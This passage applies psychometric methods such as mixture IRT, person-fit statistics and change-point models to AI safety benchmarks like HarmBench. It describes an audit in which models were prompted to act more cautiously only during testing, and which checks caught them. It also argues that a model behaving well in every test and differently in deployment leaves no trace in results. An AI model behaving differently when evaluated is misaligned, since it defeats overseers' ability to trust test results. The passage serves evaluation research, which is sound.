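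Even the two better versions rarely detected anything until the two items had shifted by about 3 units. A shift of that size lowers the pass rate for a person of average ability from 75% to 13%. BIC tends to miss classes that differ on only a few items unless the differences are large, even with 25 respondents per item, and HarmBench has only one system for every five items.

With real data, BIC can also be lowest for two classes that have the same weaknesses. In one example, Wallin and Huang analysed the answers of 605 students from Singapore and Morocco to 25 mathematics items, without telling the model which country each student came from. BIC was 15,677 for one class, 15,637 for two and 15,653 for three, so it favoured two. The classes matched the countries well. For a randomly chosen pair of students, one from each country, the model's class probabilities ranked the two correctly about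 95% of the time. Yet only one of the 25 items differed in difficulty between the classes, by just 0.12 units, so a single scale was adequate for comparing students from the two populations.

### How many respondents a mixture model needs

Sen and Cohen (2019) reviewed 101 applications of mixture IRT models and found that the median study had 1,000 respondents and the smallest had 99. To find out how many are enough, Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, simulated 158,400 tables with 100 to 5,000 respondents, 10 to 50 items, and two or three classes. They treated item parameters as accurate if the typical error was below 0.10. The mixed Rasch model needed at least 2,000 respondents to estimate item difficulties this accurately, and the mixture 2PL needed at least 3,000. They recommend 5,000 for the mixture 3PL, although its difficulty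 estimates did not meet this standard even at that sample size.

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. Sen and Cohen started every fit from the true item parameters, which are unknown in practice, and they replaced any table where the fit failed. Failures were common with 500 people or fewer.

The figures are too pessimistic in another respect. When the classes differed in average ability, the error in the difficulties never fell below 0.10, even with 5,000 people. With two classes, the smallest errors were 0.27 for an ability gap of 0.5, 0.40 for a gap of 0.8, and 0.48 for a gap of 1. Each is about half the gap. We would expect this if the program set the average ability of both classes to zero, because the whole gap would then appear in the difficulties of one class and none of it in the other. If so, the problem is the choice of scale described earlier for anchor items, and more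 respondents would not solve it. The comparisons between items within a class may still have been accurate.

In simulations with two classes and 50 items, the mixed Rasch model put at least 99% of people in the right class at every sample size, including 100. Long tests make it easy to tell which class a respondent belongs to, even when the estimates of item difficulties are poor. This is encouraging for AI evaluators, who have many items and few systems, but the simulated classes differed greatly, often by more than one log-odds unit on an item, and the analysis was given the correct number of classes.

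Estimates of individual item difficulties are uncertain when each class has few systems. If a class has 40 systems and half of them pass an item, the standard error of the item's difficulty is 1/√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.32 log-odds units. The difference in difficulty between two such classes has a standard error of 0.45, which rises to 0.75 for an item that 90% of systems pass. A real difference of 0.5 is therefore too small to detect reliably on any single item. But if all 199 direct items on a test differ by about the same amount, the average difference has a standard error of only about 0.03. A small dataset can thus be enough to show that classes differ on a type of request, even if it is too small to show that they differ on a particular prompt.

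Safety studies have covered between 77 and 192 systems, but AI researchers have larger datasets for tests of general capability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *AI Cartography*. That would be enough by Sen and Cohen's standard if fewer of the models were closely related.

With so few systems, even models without classes can be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues compared four methods of fitting three common IRT models. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both are typical of safety tests, and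 a mixture model also has to estimate the item parameters separately for each class, from a fraction of the systems.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability. They randomly split their language models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another test of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. The drop occurs partly because an item's estimated discrimination grows without limit if the item happens to divide a small set of systems perfectly, and choosing the top 25 favours such items.

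They then added priors, which pull each item's discrimination and intercept towards ordinary values unless the data provide strong evidence against them. With these priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. An evaluator who fits classes to a table of this size should also use priors, and can apply the same test to the result. The evaluator would split the systems into two halves, keeping each model family together, and fit two classes to each half. They would then match the class labels across the halves and check whether the items that separate the classes in one half also do so in the other.

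### Models with fewer differences between classes

The mixed Rasch model has many parameters because every item's difficulty can differ between classes. If an evaluator can say in advance which kinds of difference are plausible, the second class needs far fewer parameters.

The psychologist Mark Wilson proposed one such model in 1989 to study stages in children's development. In the saltus model, named after the Latin word for a leap, all classes share one set of item difficulties, but a whole type of item can become easier or harder for a class:

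log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty + shift for that class and item type

The shifts are zero for class 1, the reference class. They are also zero for one item type in every class, because shifting all types equally would be the same as changing ability. A model with two classes and three item types, such as HarmBench's direct, contextual and copyright requests, therefore needs only two shifts.

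For HarmBench's 398 items, the full model has 404 parameters: 397 difficulties, two shifts, one class size, and a mean and spread of ability for each class. The one-class Rasch model with normally distributed ability has 399. The second class adds five parameters, so it needs to raise the log-likelihood by only 11 for BIC to favor it.

| Two-class model for 398 items and 81 systems | Parameters that the second class adds | Gain needed under AIC | Gain needed under BIC |
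|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Rasch, separate total-score probabilities | 794 | 794 | 1,745 |
| Mixed Rasch, shared total-score distribution | 398 | 398 | 874 |
| Penalised mixture in which 20 items differ | 23 | 23 | 51 |
| Saltus, three item types | 5 | 5 | 11 |

In the weaker version of the running example, the true difference between classes improves the fit by about 250, which is too little for BIC to select a second class under either mixed Rasch model. The saltus model with two item types requires an improvement of only about 9, so BIC would easily select the second class from the same 81 rows.

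The saltus model requires the evaluator to name the item types before looking at the results, so it cannot discover a class that is weak on, say, half the contextual items and a quarter of the direct ones. A continuous trait for each item type could produce the same pattern as the classes. An evaluator should therefore compare a saltus model that fits well with a Rasch model that has a separate ability for each type, which needs similarly few parameters. The saltus model is preferable only if it predicts held-out systems better.

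Penalised mixtures suit a different case, in which a class departs from the common scale on a few items that nobody can name in advance. The fitting procedure minimises

−log-likelihood + penalty × sum of the absolute differences in difficulty between classes

This kind of penalty sets small differences to exactly zero. If it subtracts 0.1 at some step, a difference of 0.30 shrinks to 0.20 and a difference of 0.06 disappears. The evaluator tries a range of penalties, notes which items still differ under each, and refits the model without the penalty for those items only, to undo the shrinkage in the remaining differences. The evaluator then uses BIC to choose the penalty and the number of classes together. Wallin and Huang extended a 2024 version of this method, which handled pass/fail items, to graded responses and to classes that also differ in discrimination.

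Their later paper tests the method on simulated pass/fail results from 25 items. Ten of the items were harder for the second class, by 0.5 to 1.5 units, and the classes also differed in average ability. With 500 people, 30% or 50% of them in the second class, the method found essentially all ten items and wrongly flagged about 4% to 6% of the others. When only 10% of people were in the second class, it found 79% of the ten items. It also put 8.9% of people in the wrong class, hardly better than the 10% error from putting everyone in the larger class. In simulations where the classes differed only in ability, it wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 11% of items, and the highest rate came from a small class among 3,000 people.

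These simulations always contained two populations, and the smallest simulation had 500 people, six times the number of systems in HarmBench. In a table of 81 systems, a class with a 10% share would have eight members. Wallin and Huang describe such findings as exploratory unless outside evidence supports them. They also warn that if many items differ between classes, the penalty may select the wrong items as common to both, which would make the estimated gap in ability inaccurate. The running example is an extreme case because every item differs between its two classes. The saltus model would be a good choice for that example, but a penalised mixture would be a poor one.

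The BIC for a penalised model accounts for the 20 items that ended up differing, but not for the search through 398 items used to find them. Similarly, Wallin and Huang give no standard errors for the differences because they used the same data to select them and to estimate their size. An evaluator can allow for the search by running the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, on each table simulated from the one-class fit.

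### Testing the procedure at the evaluator's own sample size

Whether 81 systems are enough depends on the number of items, the size of the classes and how strongly the classes differ, so evaluators cannot settle it from published sample-size rules. They can check for a particular table by simulating data from one class and from two, with the two classes differing by the smallest amount that would matter in practice. For example, one class might pass 85% of direct requests and 70% of contextual ones, with the rates reversed in the other class.

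Suppose an evaluator simulates 100 such tables, each with 81 systems and the real test's items, and the procedure finds two classes in 90 of them. If it then finds only one class in the real table, the real systems are unlikely to contain two classes that differ as much as the simulated ones. But if it finds two classes in only 15 of the simulated tables, finding one class in the real table is almost no evidence against a second class, and the evaluator should report that the procedure would probably have missed it. The evaluator can repeat the simulation with a second class of eight systems instead of 40 to see how much the chance of detection falls.

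The simulated systems should also be as closely related as the real ones. If 20 of the 81 real systems descend from one base model, simulating 81 independent systems will make the procedure look more reliable than it is. The simplest correction is to simulate and analyse only one system per family. For many safety tests, that leaves a few dozen systems. A model with a separate difficulty for every item in every class is unlikely to work with so few, and a saltus model with two or three item types may be the only mixture worth fitting.

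## Detecting a system that answers in two ways within one test

A latent class model gives each system one label for its whole row of results, so it misdescribes a system that treats some items as tests and others as ordinary use. An evaluator can look for such systems with a person-fit statistic, which measures how plausible a system's pattern of passes and failures is, given its ability. With item parameters from a reference group of systems, the evaluator can compute this statistic for a single new system, even when the table of results is too small to support a second class.

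### Calculating l_z for one row

A popular person-fit statistic, l_z, starts from l, the log-likelihood of a single row, which adds up the log-probabilities of its results:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

The expected value and standard deviation describe systems of the same ability that follow the fitted scale. An item with pass probability P adds P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) to the expected value and P(1 − P) × [ln(P / (1 − P))]² to the variance.

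Suppose a system takes four Rasch items, fails the two easy ones and passes the two hard ones. If the item difficulties are symmetric around 0, two passes give it an estimated ability of 0.

| Difficulty | P(pass) | Result | Log-probability of the result | Expected log-probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | fail | −2.127 | −0.365 | 0.420 |
| −1 | 0.73 | fail | −1.313 | −0.582 | 0.197 |
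| +1 | 0.27 | pass | −1.313 | −0.582 | 0.197 |
| +2 | 0.12 | pass | −2.127 | −0.365 | 0.420 |
| Total | | 2 passes | −6.880 | −1.895 | 1.233 |

This gives l_z = (−6.880 + 1.895) / √1.233 = −4.49, and low values indicate misfit. A system that passed the two easy items instead would have the same pass rate and ability estimate, but an l_z of +0.91.

On a long test, l_z at a system's true ability roughly follows a standard normal distribution, in which values below −4.49 occur about four times in a million. This test has only four items, far too few for that approximation. Under the Rasch model, about one in 500 systems that pass two of the four items would produce this row.

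A longer test doesn't remove another problem, which is that the evaluator has to estimate ability from the same row. The estimate moves towards the value that makes the row most probable, so l_z varies less than the normal distribution predicts, and normal cutoffs miss some misfitting rows. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simpler form of it, which subtracts the following amount from the variance of l:

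variance of the ability estimate × (sum over items of slope × ln(P / (1 − P)))²

Here the slope is the rate at which an item's pass probability rises with ability. In the four-item example the correction is zero, because the easy and hard items cancel. For a system with ability +2, the correction removes 36% of the variance. On a long test with the same mix of items, an uncorrected cutoff with an intended false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of only about 2% for such systems. Many systems on safety tests are in this position because most of the items are easy for them.

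### An audit of altered behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took their cutoff from real systems instead of the normal distribution. They calculated l_z for 171 language models on 196 of HarmBench's direct requests and found that 10% of the models had values of −0.87 or lower. They treated any run at or below that value as suspicious, which set the false-alarm rate at 10%. About 19% of values in a standard normal distribution would be that low, so the real values had a shorter lower tail, as expected when ability is estimated.

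The researchers then used system prompts to make models more cautious than usual during the test. In one condition, the instruction applied to every item. In one of the two selective conditions, it applied only to items in the model's weakest category of harm, and in the other, only to items containing a particular cue. The researchers tried three wordings of each instruction. The person-fit check did not use ordinary runs of the same model or information about which runs had been altered.

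| Where behaviour changed | Flagged, plain wording | Flagged, persona wording | Flagged, incentive wording | Flagged, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with a cue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person fit works well when only part of the behaviour changes, but the sample is small. Even if the runs were independent, 28 detections in 31 runs would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 75% and 97%. A long test doesn't seem necessary, because with 100 items and the plain wording, the check flagged all 11 runs in which one category changed.

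The rate in the last row is low because a system whose log-odds of passing rise by the same amount on every item gives exactly the pattern of responses the Rasch model predicts for a system with higher ability. Person-fit statistics use that higher ability, so the responses look normal. The incentive wording may have been easier to detect because it affected some items more than others, but ten runs are too few to tell.

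An evaluator who has an earlier ability estimate for the system can catch the uniform change by comparing it with a new one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated ability again from 40 items and flagged a run if the shift was large enough for a 40-item test to detect. The uniform instruction raised ability by a median of 1.69 log-odds units, enough to lift the chance of a pass from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. The selective instructions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. This check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and combined with person fit it detected 94% to 97% of runs in every condition. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to person fit alone. The combined rate is probably higher, because an ordinary system can fail either check.

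Auditors also can't tell from a shift in ability what caused it. The developer may have updated the model, or a hosting company may have begun serving a different one under the same name. The audit therefore included a third check, which compared each system's responses with its earlier responses to the same items. For one model, 33.6% of the results on TruthfulQA had changed after two months. The researchers expected only 2.0% from ordinary variation and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. But they also report that a model's results typically differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items across repeated collections, because the automated scoring was sensitive to small differences in wording. The 33.6% change is much less striking when compared with that 25%.

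All the altered behaviour in the audit came from prompts, not training. In a plain-language summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their prompted models are probably easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. They have not shown that the checks would detect a model trained to evade them. A system that still failed harder items more often than easier ones would have an unremarkable l_z.

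Person fit statistics are sensitive to any kind of departure from the scale, so they are less powerful than a test for one particular kind. If an evaluator suspects that a certain cue changes a system's behaviour, a better method is to estimate ability separately from the items with and without the cue and compare the two estimates. With 98 items in each set and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.23 for each estimate and 0.32 for their difference. A gap of one log-odds unit would then be about three standard errors.

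### When a consistent system looks inconsistent

Person fit compares a system with the group used to estimate the item parameters. If that group contains a large class and a small one, the large class mostly determines which items count as easy, so a member of the small class can get a low l_z without changing its behaviour.

In the weaker version of the running example, the difficulties are −0.25 and +0.25. If 90% of systems belong to class 1 and every system takes 50 items of each kind, a typical class 1 system has an l_z of about +0.25 on the pooled scale, and a typical class 2 system has an l_z of about −2.25. A cutoff that flags 10% of all systems, as in the audit, will flag about 73% of class 2 and 3% of class 1. The false-alarm rate of 10% is an average over the two classes.

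With difficulties of −2 and +2, the typical class 2 system would have an l_z of about −17. But if the two classes were equally large, the pooled scale would give every item a pass probability of 0.50 at ability 0. Every possible row would then be equally probable, so the variance of l would be zero and l_z would be undefined. It therefore couldn't detect a system that changed its rules partway through such a test.

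If the evaluator has a trustworthy class model, calculating l_z from the difficulties in the system's own class solves the problem, but most safety tables are too small to support such a model. It is more practical to check which items produced the low value. If several unrelated systems get low values because of the same items, a small class is a plausible explanation. If one system's results on those items change when the evaluator removes a suspected cue, the system is probably responding to the cue.

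A person-fit statistic may also flag weak systems more often than strong ones. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied one to language models' answers to medical exam questions and found far more anomalous patterns among results with low estimated ability. Lucky guesses on hard multiple-choice questions could explain some of them. On a refusal test, a lenient judge could have a similar effect by passing a few unsafe responses to the hardest requests.

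False alarms also outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. Suppose two of 100 systems behave selectively. At the audit's rates, an evaluator would flag about two of those and about ten of the other 98. For suspected cheating, Sinharay recommends combining person fit with other evidence, such as seating charts or follow-up interviews. Someone testing an AI system can read the unexpected responses and rerun the items, which takes much less work than interviewing a student.

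### Locating a change partway through a test

Psychometricians have built models to find where in a test a person's behaviour changed, which a low l_z doesn't show. They built them mostly to study people who run out of time. Counting blank answers doesn't identify all of these people, because many guess when time is short, as Boughton and Yamamoto (2007) explain in *A HYBRID Model for Test Speededness*.

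The HYBRID model combines an ability scale with latent classes. Yamamoto (1989) introduced it in *Hybrid Model of IRT and Latent Class Models* and later adapted it to tests taken under time pressure. In the adapted version, a person answers according to ability up to some item and guesses at random on the rest. Each possible switching point defines a latent class, and one more class contains people who never switch.

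Suppose a person would pass each of the last eight items with probability 0.88 when answering normally and 0.25 when guessing, and that they pass two of the eight. These results are (0.25/0.88)² × (0.75/0.12)⁶, or about 4,800, times as probable if the person guessed on all eight items as if they answered them normally. The model locates a switch by making the same comparison for every possible switching point.

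In *Estimating the Effects of Test Length and Test Time on Parameter Estimation*, Yamamoto (1995) applied the model to an experimental version of TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. For nearly 20% of test-takers, the last 20% of their answers did not reflect their ability. A 50-minute limit affected more people than a limit of 55 or 60 minutes. In *Modeling the Mixture of IRT and Pattern Responses*, Everson and Yamamoto (1995) also found switching points in two reading tests, taken by 5,997 and 752 people.

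In 2002, Bolt, Cohen and Wollack instead adapted Rost's mixed Rasch model to have two classes. Item difficulties are the same for both classes early in the test, but from a chosen item onwards, every item is harder for the class that is short of time. The other class's difficulties then measure how hard the late items are for people with enough time. In *A speeded item response model with gradual process change*, Goegebeur, De Boeck and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to require all hurried people to start hurrying at the same item, or to have them switch suddenly to pure guessing, as HYBRID does. In their model, each person has a separate starting point and rate of decline. For example, a person's chance of passing equally difficult items on a 40-item test might be 0.78 up to item 30, then fall to 0.50 by item 35 and 0.34 by item 40.

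Wallin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points*, keep a sudden change but let it come at a different item for each person. After that item, the log-odds of a pass fall by an amount that depends on the item:

log-odds of a pass = intercept + discrimination × ability − drop, if the item comes after the change

They estimate the drops, the abilities and the distribution of change points together. In simulations, allowing for the change greatly reduced the error in ability estimates for people under time pressure.

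These models use the order of the items, which usually means little on an AI safety test. If an evaluator sends each prompt in a new conversation, the system has no earlier items to react to. Order matters when the items share one long conversation, or when a hosting company replaces the model while the evaluator is still collecting responses. In other cases, the evaluator could sort the items by something that might change the system's behaviour, such as how artificial each prompt looks, and search for a change point along that ordering. To estimate how often the search would find a change point by chance, the evaluator could run it on tables simulated from a model without one.

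If a system takes the same test repeatedly and is cautious in half of its runs and careless in the other half, an evaluator cannot see this pattern from the total number of passes on each item. An evaluator who records which run each pass came from can see that the passes are concentrated in the same runs.

### Leaked items and training data

Some people do unusually well on part of a test because they have seen those items before. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, put both people and items into latent classes to detect this:

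log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty + advantage, if the person has seen leaked items and this item leaked

The ordinary Rasch model holds for every other combination of person and item. Wallin and Huang note that this has the same structure as a search for differential item functioning (DIF) when neither the groups nor the affected items are known.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on the results of 1,624 people who took a 170-item licensing exam. The organisation that ran the exam had investigated and identified 41 likely cheats and 64 leaked items, but the researchers used this information only to check their results. When a likely cheat was paired at random with someone who was not, the model ranked the likely cheat as more suspicious 87% of the time, compared with 55% for total scores. For items, the corresponding figures were 84% and 52%.

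The estimated advantage was 0.895, which multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.4. With it, somebody who would normally pass half of the leaked items would pass about 71%. Adding response times improved the ranking of people only slightly, from 87% to 89%. The model counts any departure from the Rasch scale as prior knowledge, even if a second trait caused it, so Chen and colleagues recommend using the results only for initial screening.

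The AI counterpart of a leaked item is a test prompt that appears in a system's training data. A developer could, perhaps unintentionally, train a system to refuse the published HarmBench prompts, and the system might still comply with similar requests it hadn't seen. If only some systems were trained on the prompts, they would do better on those items than their other results predict, and the model could in principle identify both the systems and the items.

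However, every developer has access to published prompts. If all the systems had trained on the same items, the statistical model would estimate that those items were easy, because it can detect an advantage only by comparing systems that have it with systems that don't. The licensing exam also had more than nine times as many test-takers as the person-fit audit had AI models. Writing new prompts that match the old ones in topic and form is a more dependable check. If experts consider the two sets equally hard and a system passes 90% of the old prompts but 70% of the new ones, training on the old prompts is a likely explanation. This comparison works even if every system has seen the old prompts.

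### Behaviour that changes only after testing

Each of these methods relies on a difference in the results between items, between runs, or between one test and an earlier one. None of them can detect a system that behaves the same way throughout every test and changes only afterwards, because its results contain no such difference.

Suppose system A always behaves as it does in testing, while system B has the same pass probabilities during tests but complies with far more harmful requests in ordinary use. Any table of results is equally probable for both:

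P(table, given B) / P(table, given A) = 1

By Bayes' rule, the table doesn't change the odds between the two. An evaluator who thought there was a 5% chance that a system was like B should still think so after it passes 100 items or 10,000. More trials per item don't help, and neither does comparing the results with an earlier ability estimate if that estimate also came from a test the system could recognise.

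Evidence about B has to come from situations that B doesn't treat as tests. An evaluator could add unaltered requests from real use to the test. If the system recognised the other items as tests but not these, its behaviour would differ within the table of results, and person fit or a comparison of the two sets might detect the difference. Agreement between the two sets would be reassuring only to the extent that the system couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart, and the pass/fail results cannot establish that.

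## Reporting results when one pass rate would mislead

A pass rate can mislead even when a system behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, because users may send a different mix of requests from the one on the test. An evaluator therefore has to say which requests a reported pass rate applies to.

### From the test's mix to the mix in use

In the running example, both classes pass 50% of a test with equal numbers of direct and contextual requests. Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests a system receives in deployment are contextual. The share that get a safe response is then

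class 1: 0.9 × 0.119 + 0.1 × 0.881 = 19.5%

class 2: 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 80.5%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, a class 1 system would answer about 8,050 unsafely and a class 2 system about 1,950.

Now suppose the developer of a new system publishes only its pass rate, which is 50%. Both classes have that pass rate, so it doesn't help identify the system's class. If 70% of the developer's other systems belong to class 1, a reasonable probability that the new one does too is 0.7, and its expected rate of safe responses in deployment is 0.7 × 19.5% + 0.3 × 80.5% = 37.8%.

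No system in either class has a rate close to 37.8%. If the evaluator required at least 30%, the average would meet the requirement, but the system itself probably would not. The report should therefore give both possible rates and their probabilities beside the average. It should also show what happens if the estimated mix is wrong.

| Share of harmful requests that are contextual | Safe responses, class 1 | Safe responses, class 2 | Average, if P(class 1) = 0.7 |
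|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 40.9% |
| 90% | 19.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| 95% | 15.7% | 84.3% | 36.3% |

Between the 80% and 95% rows, the average falls by less than 5 points while the class 1 rate falls by more than 11. When the possible rates are this far apart, a few more test items are more useful than a careful average, because a class 1 system would typically pass one out of ten contextual requests and a class 2 system would pass nine.

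*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends a similar adjustment, which multiplies the failure rate for each category of harm by how common that category is in real use. On one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, these categories make up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. The model would therefore respond unsafely to a self-harm request about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and to a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000, which is six times as often even though the refusal rates differ by less than three points.

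This calculation counts every failure equally. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. If some failures are much worse than others, the evaluator should report the worse ones separately.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts in each category resemble the real requests. Developers often choose test prompts because they are hard, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had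 selected because they caused failures in the past predicted it 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The method was less dependable for the frequencies themselves. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often the model used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and relatively little to changes in what users asked. Evaluators outside a company can use WildChat in place of private conversations, but this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.4. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

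### Choosing what to report

An evaluator can work through these options in order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. If the test items are a representative sample of requests in use, and only the total number of safe responses matters, report one pass rate.
2. If item difficulties hold across groups of systems, report one ability, together with the pass rate it predicts on a stated set of items.
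3. If known categories of item explain why one scale doesn't fit, report a score for each category.
4. If classes with their own item difficulties survive the checks for other explanations, and also improve predictions for new systems, report each system's class probabilities and the expected result for each class.
5. Otherwise, report the pass rate on the exact items tested and make no claim beyond them.

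With a representative sample, an evaluator can estimate a system's overall pass rate without knowing that the classes exist. If the evaluator draws 500 harmful requests at random from the deployment in the example, a class 1 system will pass about 98 of them. That gives an estimate of about 19.5%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the US standards agency's work on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. A report of test results should state which accuracy it gives. In the running example, it should also describe the wider population, since a balanced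 test represents only a balanced mix of requests.

Even a sound average doesn't show whether failures recur on the same items. Models that NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem and more from one problem to another. A safety evaluator who has repeated runs can also check whether failures are concentrated on a few prompts or scattered across many. Users can reliably reproduce a failure that happens on every run of a few prompts, but one that happens occasionally on many prompts is harder to predict or fix.

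Reporting a single ability for each system can be enough even when a two-class model fits best, as in Wallin and Huang's analysis of students from Singapore and Morocco. Abilities mean little to most readers, so the report should translate them into expected pass rates. For example, a system with an ability of +1 is expected to pass 73% of Rasch items of difficulty 0.

Readers usually want a total as well as category scores, but the weights used to calculate it can change the order of the systems. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines several benchmarks of how AI models affect people. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on beneficial effects overall but scored best for them on the creativity benchmark. Terra had a small lead over Luna, and leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed their order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that equal weights also give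 extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks share, and they ask evaluators to justify the weights in any total. For a release decision, the natural choice is to weight each category by its share of use, adjusted for severity.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting Harmony, a measure of how evenly performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark, beside the average. Harmony varied widely across 19 language model benchmarks. A low value is a useful warning, but it can't replace the category scores. The two classes in the running example are equally uneven in opposite directions, so a measure of evenness alone couldn't distinguish between them.

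### Average performance or latent ability

The choice between reporting a pass rate and reporting an ability reflects a disagreement about what a test measures. On one view, a score measures average performance on a particular population of tasks, and the evaluator needn't assume that a hidden trait produces it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this view of benchmarks for prediction models, treating them as measures of how well a model predicts on a specific problem. On the other view, a score is evidence of a latent ability that also affects results on items outside the test. Jo and Wilson don't think either view is always better, but they object that evaluators seldom say which one they are using, even though the resulting numbers mean different things.

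Forecasts based on ability estimates and on average pass rates can differ for systems with equal accuracy. In the earlier two-item example, each system passed one item, but their abilities were +0.86 and −0.86 because the items had different discriminations. On a new item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, those abilities give the systems a 70% and a 30% chance of passing, while a forecast based on their average pass rates would be 50% for both. With a longer test, an evaluator could give both systems new items and see which forecast was closer.

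In practice, the disagreement between accuracy and ability may be small. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models on eight tasks and found that the two measures generally ranked the models in the same order. The difference was clearer when they compared tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a lower ability on the sarcasm task because its questions were easier.

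For a release decision, average performance in use is closer to what people care about. Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks should simply predict outcomes such as safety incidents, and reply that prediction and an explicit theory of ability complement each other. The running example supports them. The developer wants to know the 19.5% in deployment, but nobody can derive it from the 50% on a balanced test without explaining why a system passes some items and fails others. A single ability can't explain this either, because it is the same for both classes.

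### Whether category scores make classes unnecessary

An evaluator may not need classes, because category scores can be weighted by their shares in use. A system that passes 44 of 50 direct requests and 6 of 50 contextual ones scores 88% and 12%. If direct requests make up 10% of use and contextual requests 90%, the weighted pass rate is 0.1 × 88% + 0.9 × 12% = 19.6%, which matches the class 1 result apart from rounding. This calculation requires no mixture model and no data from other systems. It also works for a system that passes 30 of the 50 requests in each category and so resembles neither class.

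Rijmen and De Boeck's result makes the objection stronger, because two fitted classes may be only a rough version of the category scores.

I think this objection is right whenever the evaluator knows the relevant categories. 

HarmBench already labels its requests as direct, contextual or copyright. A report that scores the three types separately, as Stewart and colleagues did, would gain little from latent class labels.

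Category scores can't distinguish the classes when nobody has labelled the items by the feature that matters. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, including operational planning and narrative role-play. Suppose half of a test's direct items and half of its contextual items ask for a plan, the rest ask for role-play, and nobody recorded which is which. One class of systems passes 88% of the planning items and 12% of the role-play items, and the other class does the reverse. Both classes then score 50% in both the direct and contextual categories. If 90% of harmful requests in actual use involved role-play, the two classes would again respond safely to 19.5% and 80.5% of those requests.

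Rost's model can find this split without the missing labels. The evaluator could then read the items that separate the classes, label those items, and report scores for planning and role-play. The evaluator would use the mixture model only to prepare the report, which could consist entirely of category scores.

An exploratory model with two abilities might identify the same items without assuming classes, so finding them wouldn't establish that there are two kinds of system. With only a few dozen systems, either method will probably detect only large splits. Class probabilities belong in the report itself when they predict something the category scores can't, such as results on an untested type of request, or when the developer has released only a total score.

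### Ranking systems from different classes

Evaluators need anchor items, which are equally hard in both classes, to rank systems from different classes by ability. Without anchors, the ability ranking depends on an arbitrary convention, as the running example shows, but evaluators can still rank the systems by their pass rates on a stated mix of items.

| Convention | Ability in class 1 | Ability in class 2 | Apparently safer |
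|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulties average zero within each class | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Direct items are equally hard for both classes | 0 | −4 | class 1 |
| Contextual items are equally hard for both classes | 0 | +4 | class 2 |

Choi and Cohen (2019), in *Comparison of Scale Identification Methods in Mixture IRT Models*, simulated three methods of fixing the scale across classes. The choice of method had no effect on the mixed Rasch model or the mixture 2PL, but only anchor items worked well for selecting the correct mixture 3PL. Every pass probability is the same under all three methods, so a mixed Rasch model's good fit is no reason to trust the ranking its default settings produce.

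A leaderboard that puts every system on one scale can hide this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits its scale to benchmark averages because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. It acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Averages also hide item differences that cancel out, and Wallin and Huang warn that the individual items may still be unacceptable for the test's purpose.

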